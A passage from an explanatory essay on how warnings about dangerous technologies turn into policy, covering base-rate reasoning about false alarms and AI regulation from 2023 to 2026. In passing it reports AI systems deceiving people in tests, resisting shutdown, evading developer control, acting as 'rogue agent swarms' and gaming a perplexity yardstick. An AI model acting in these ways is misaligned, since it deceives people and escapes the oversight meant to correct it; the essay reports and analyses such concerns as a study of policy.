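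Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". This weakens his case, because people usually decide to restrain something after others have warned them about it. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, and in the Second World War each side also knew that the other could retaliate. Fear may have helped prevent these disasters. If so, ignoring the next warning because earlier disasters did not happen would remove part of what prevented them.

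### A warning that people acted on

The loss of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, is the clearest example of a disaster that a warning helped prevent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it to a loose oxygen atom, after which the chlorine can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way.

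CFC makers said the theory that their gases destroyed ozone was unproven. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the gases had many other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFCs and, after amendments, ended nearly all production. When the protocol was agreed, DuPont, the largest maker, already supported limits and was developing substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. NASA researchers who simulated a world without the treaty found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

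The threat to the ozone layer was real, although few people worry about it now and a 1994 book on environmental exaggeration treated it as overblown. The difference from AI is that scientists could test the reaction that destroys ozone in a laboratory and measure the hole, so sceptics ran out of arguments while there was still time to act.

### How many alarms were really false

Critics of regulation have collected many supposed false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, checked 88 of them against reports by scientific bodies. They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that it did not pose the suspected risk. The 88 cases fall into six groups:

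| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | The ozone layer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

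Only 4 of the 88 alarms, or 5 percent, met the definition of a false alarm. This is a strong reply to the critics who drew up the lists, since 28 of the alarms they called false were real dangers. But the definition leaves out every alarm that governments ignored, including the baseless claim that a vaccine causes autism, so the share of all alarms that were false is probably higher. If all 11 ignored alarms and all 32 unsettled ones were false, the total would rise to 47, or 53 percent. The true share is probably well between 5 and 53 percent, since one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

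Other scientists might also sort the cases differently. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox challenged the classification when it first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The 88 cases are not a random sample of alarms, because they come from people looking for examples of overreaction. The European Environment Agency chose its 34 case studies for the opposite purpose, to show what happens when governments ignore early warnings. Only 5 of them describe precautionary action, but because of how the agency chose them, that share is weak evidence of how often warnings in general are right.

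### What survivors cannot see

Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each go through ten scares. If every scare carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, about 350 planets survive. If the risk is 0.1 percent, about 990 survive. Historians on every surviving planet would look back on ten scares and no extinctions, whether the risk had been large or small.

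Our survival may still be evidence that the risk was small. Survival is more likely when the risk is small, but philosophers disagree about whether observers can infer from being alive that the risk was probably small. The record of smaller disasters is less disputed as evidence, because people survive them and write them down. A technology that could kill everyone would often cause lesser catastrophes first, so a long history without any would be reassuring. For AI, that history is short and already includes the attack on Hugging Face.

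### How much an alarm should count

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of new technologies are gravely dangerous, and that people are alarmed by 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are gravely dangerous, and 45 of those cause alarm. Of the other 950, 285 also cause alarm. So of the 330 technologies that alarm people, 45, or about 14 percent, are gravely dangerous.

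In this example, sceptics can truthfully say that 86 percent of alarms are false. Yet hearing one should nearly triple our estimate of the danger, from 5 percent to 14. If nobody is alarmed, the danger falls to 5 in 670, or less than 1 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of technologies that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that cause alarm, and *f* the share of the others that do, then

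chance of danger after an alarm = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Share dangerous (*p*) | Dangerous ones that cause alarm (*s*) | Others that cause alarm (*f*) | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| 1% | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 5% | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% |

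The fourth row resembles the situation with new media and children. Nearly every new medium has alarmed parents, so one more alarm is almost no evidence of harm, and only direct studies of the children can help show whether the medium harms them. The last row might describe warnings from a technology's own makers. Makers often keep quiet about real dangers, which lowers *s*, but they rarely warn that a harmless product could kill everyone, which lowers *f* even more. An alarm is more informative when the ratio of *s* to *f* is higher, and the ratio is 12 in that row, compared with 3 in the first. If Ball is right that AI companies spread the story of extinction because it serves them, *f* is higher for them than for other makers, and their warnings deserve less weight.

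History can give a rough estimate of *f* for recurring fears, such as those about jobs or new media. It also shows that insiders can be wrong, that the most dire forecasts usually are, and that a warning people act on can look foolish afterward. But it cannot give *p* for technologies that might end humanity, because there have been very few candidates and the result depends on which inventions a historian counts. A list that includes the phonograph will have a lower *p* than one limited to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Tests of AI systems and reports of how they behave in use are much better evidence about AI than any such list.

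The probability of a disaster is also not enough to decide what to do, because false alarms can do harm too. In 1976 a new swine flu infected twelve American soldiers, and one died. Fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, the government vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysis, and some died. Hansen and Tickner count this among their four genuine false positives, though they think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials feared that distributing it would then take too long. With a stockpile, the false alarm would have cost only money, but a real epidemic might have spread before enough people were vaccinated.

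## How concern about AI has become policy

Governments worried about AI have mostly prepared and monitored, like the adviser who wanted to stockpile the swine flu vaccine and watch. They have hired experts to test models, made companies publish their safety plans and asked for early access to new systems. They have hardly ever stopped a company from releasing a frontier model. The US government did so in June 2026 but relented in less than three weeks.

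### Summits and an order, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks later, just after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held that November at Bletchley Park, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a non-binding declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fear of AI clearly led to the summit, though Sunak also wanted to attract the industry to Britain. The most useful step taken alongside the declaration was the creation of a British institute that tests frontier models, often before their release.

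The mood had changed by the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. The order put safety first among its eight principles and called for standardized evaluations of AI systems. It also covered workers, privacy, civil rights and competition, so fear of a catastrophe was only one of its causes. Its firmest rule required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to notify the government and share the results of safety tests.

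A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of weights times the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with one trillion weights that learns from 15 trillion fragments takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, whereas nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant in the pause letter. But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

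President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. It had lasted less than fifteen months.

### State laws

California came close to a much stricter law. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, helped to sponsor the bill. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after heavy lobbying by AI companies and investors. He objected that it singled out expensive models when a cheaper one might be just as dangerous.

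Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended starting with transparency, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of such risks. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It addresses the fear of losing control of AI by expressly covering harm from a model that evades its developer's control. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

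New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to the California law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Concern about child safety led to legislation separately. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind minors that they are talking to a machine. Parents whose children had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots had campaigned for it. Earlier that year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, partly because of the same concern. The ban's opponents talked mostly about children, artists and states'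 rights, and much less about extinction.

### Europe's law and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so the alarm of 2023 cannot have caused the proposal. The original proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as governments scoring their citizens' behavior, and set strict rules for others, such as hiring and policing.

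The alarm about AI did influence the duties for general-purpose models that lawmakers added to the EU's AI Act after ChatGPT's release. Developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must normally test it for "systemic risks", reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with self-regulation, partly to protect their start-ups, but failed.

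The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Three months later the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it was also under pressure from governments and businesses afraid of falling behind the United States and China. The proposed delay covered rules about familiar harms, such as unfair hiring, but not the rules that came from the newer fear of advanced AI.

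### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order of his own, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but it also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The developer of a model that scores above a threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under a clause quoted by the legal site Mondaq (2026), nothing in this part of the order creates a "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement.

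Fear caused this order too, but it was mainly fear of misuse. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of debate between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials who disliked regulation. In April, Anthropic had limited its model Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model was skilled at hacking. The order's stated justification is that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations" (Roll Call, 2026).

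Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its export controls on sensitive technology to bar Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the department's rules, giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company cut off everyone late that evening, presumably because it could not check each user's citizenship. Access returned on July 1. Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a review of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

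The administration cited national security, which may have been its real reason. But it had quarreled with Anthropic that winter over military uses of the company's models, and the process gave outsiders little information to judge by. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the decision and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no such review was required.

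The June order's framework has also stayed secret, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether companies may still share their models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice, since OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Developers have a strong reason to volunteer after seeing a rival's products suddenly become unavailable.

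### Washington after the September alarm

Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 by calling the danger a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. Some Republicans disagreed, including Senator Thom Tillis, who rejected the word "hoax" and wanted the industry to start a kind of Manhattan Project to work out rules for itself, some of which Congress could then make law.

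Members of Congress had plenty of proposals:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety plans, and block state laws on AI development for three years | Catastrophic risk |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced models | Hacking by agents, loss of control |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" and let federal officials order a shutdown | Models that resist human intervention |
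| Lawler and Gottheimer | Set standards for identifying and tracking agents | Agents that nobody can trace or stop |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department writes rules | Human extinction and other catastrophes |

The first four pairs each join a Republican and a Democrat. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year before the alarm, so they had a proposal ready when the subject became front-page news, consistent with Kingdon's theory. In a letter asking Senate leaders for a vote, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran worked on their bill shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. The sponsors' words and the timing both suggest that these two bills reflect fear of uncontrolled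 AI.

A kill switch is easiest to understand as the power to cut off a model running on its developer's own computers. It would not stop a copy that someone had stolen or that an agent had moved elsewhere. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature because AI cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that he prefers compulsory monitoring. The Senate blocked a similar bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, that September.

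Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went furthest. They announced their bill in September and unveiled it on September 23. It would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as a system's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. Read literally, the deception provision could cover models already on sale, since some have deceived people in tests. Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it.

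Sanders argued that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them continue. The insiders' warnings thus led directly to the most restrictive bill in Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for something more measured.

None of this became law that autumn. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. By late September, the only measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

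### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. They plan bills on electricity costs, companies' liability for harm and independent testing of advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named energy costs as a priority. Committee chairs can also compel AI executives to testify under oath, which doesn't require the president's signature.

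Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. To override a veto, a bill's supporters need 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they need many Republicans. They could instead attach AI rules to a spending or defense bill that Trump would find hard to veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees an advantage in the veto because it could force Democrats to settle for light rules.

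Several members of Congress are preparing for a longer effort. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran are launching a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a committee of both chambers modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 in the same law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control. That committee lasted until 1977, which is an encouraging precedent for a long-term effort, but it became a firm supporter of the industry it oversaw, which makes it a poor model for independent oversight.

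A string of technology failures hit Microsoft, the aviation authorities and others in November. Giella reports that they increased worry about AI, although officials found no cyberattack and no link between the failures. An event can strengthen fear of a technology that did not cause it, as European officials found when they vouched for modified crops after mad cow disease.

### Votes against data centers

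The AI industry's clearest defeats on election day were local. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 measures to restrict data centers and sided against the data centers on all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota.

Fear of AI probably played a modest part in the local votes against data centers. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Little in the campaigns suggests that voters thought they were preventing a superintelligence. Dislike of AI may have made them less willing to put up with these problems, which could be tested by comparing these votes with votes on warehouses or power stations of similar size.

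These votes still bind developers, unlike most measures inspired by fear of extinction. They also changed how politicians see the subject. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in important races. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats did well that year for other reasons too, so nobody can say how many votes the nickname won her.

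### What the companies did

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

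Anthropic's training delay is a real sacrifice that no law required, but it probably reduces the danger only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

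The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

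perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose the model gave the two words in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers first train a model to predict text and then reward it for completing tasks. A company at its perplexity limit could do more of this reward training, which can make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction. The proposal would then push companies toward training the measure doesn't capture.

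Concern within the companies explains much of this, since their leaders had expressed it for months. The companies also had a political reason, because four weeks earlier voters had given Congress to a party that promised to regulate them. Comic-book publishers had likewise adopted their code when they feared a law. But fear of regulation explains a purely voluntary pledge better than it explains Amodei's position, since he was asking for compulsory audits at the same time.

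### China's response

China already regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to put many chatbots through a security assessment and register them before offering them to the public, and must keep their output within political limits. The main motive for these rules was the Communist Party's wish to control information, and there is little sign that fear of human extinction played a part. In a September post defending his own refusal to regulate AI, Trump nevertheless said that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in its way.

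Some official language in China has since moved closer to that of Western researchers. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

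Chinese officials learn from party journals what they may safely discuss, so the essay makes a serious conversation with American negotiators easier. It also weakens the claim that China's leaders do not take the risk seriously. However, the essay does not have the force of law, and China would also gain if such talk persuaded Americans to slow down.

### Where concern fails to become law

Most Americans express worry about AI, but several things make that worry less likely to produce a federal law. One is that AI still ranks low among the issues that decide people's votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, even in a year when voters rejected data centers almost everywhere. Senators therefore risk little by ignoring AI, except where someone proposes a data center.

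Those who do want to act disagree about which harm comes first. Electricity bills, chatbots and children, hacking, liability and superintelligence all compete for committee time, and a bill that combines them gives everyone something to oppose. The Obernolte–Trahan bill, for example, offers safety plans to people who fear a catastrophe and a single set of national rules to companies that dislike dealing with fifty sets of state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about advanced AI, and some Democrats oppose it because it would suspend state laws.

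Campaign money is another reason for caution. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. Stan reports that AI funds together spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, or about $1.2 million per race. They clashed hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters wanted.

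The money bought few visible victories after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Altman himself said AI money in politics was not working. But such funds also try to discourage politicians from taking up an issue at all, and election results would not show whether they had succeeded. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

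The argument about competition with China has probably stopped more bills than AI companies' donations have, because it also persuades people who take no money from those companies. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If he is right, a country that pauses alone would lose to those that continue. The Sanders–Casar bill would order American diplomats to seek an international ban, but the domestic pause would start first. Amodei says he would accept a truly global and verifiable pause but thinks one is unlikely. Meanwhile, he wants to restrict chip exports so that democracies can slow down without being overtaken. China would probably object to those restrictions much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

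Verification is the hardest problem because it would remain even if all the politicians agreed. A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. A satellite can show that the building exists and is using power, but not whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out with access to the chips or the company's records, but no government has yet agreed to admit a rival's inspectors. That is why the July letter asked for verification tools before asking anyone to slow down.

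### Too little law, or bad law already

Critics who think governments have done too little can point out that, more than three years after the heads of three leading AI companies warned of extinction, no federal statute requires those companies to test a model before releasing it. Laws in California and New York mostly require companies to describe what they do, and the fines for failing to do so are small. The June order set up a federal review. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approves of its structure but faults it for leaving participation voluntary. A company that finds a dangerous fault just before a rival's launch has a strong incentive to skip a voluntary review.

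Other critics think fear has already produced bad rules, and their best evidence is the letter to Anthropic. Officials removed two products from the market overnight, without consulting other agencies or publishing a standard that companies could try to meet, and then reversed the decision. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order likewise relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, answers objections and can be taken to court. By the end of June, some people in the industry would have preferred a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The secrecy also makes favoritism easy, because outsiders cannot check whether officials treat friendly and unfriendly companies alike.

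The two complaints largely share a cause. When officials are frightened and have no statute to follow, they use whatever powers they have, which in June were export controls. A law with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal would address most of Heath's objections and Olaizola Rosenblat's. It would not satisfy people who think the danger is imaginary, or those who think no test could make superintelligence safe enough to build.

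### The five questions

| | First wave, 2023–25 | Second wave, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Researchers and the heads of AI companies | The same people, joined by hundreds of employees |
| What spread it | ChatGPT and open letters, without any accident | Models skilled at hacking, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation |
| Who resisted | Most large AI companies, their investors and later the Trump administration | Trump, Republican leaders and funds such as Leading the Future |
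| What rule, how soon | A US order in five months, a state law in 28 | A voluntary federal review about two months after Mythos Preview, but no federal law by early December |
| Did it last | The order did not, but the state laws have so far | The export controls lasted 19 days, and the rest is too recent to judge |

Times in the first column are measured from the May 2023 statement. Congress took seventeen months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so its failure to pass one within three months of the September alarm is not yet unusual.

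The testing staff have survived best. Britain's testing institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one, which the Commerce Department set up at the time of Biden's order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after Trump revoked that order. Both dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing models, much as Downs would have predicted of agencies created at the height of public interest.
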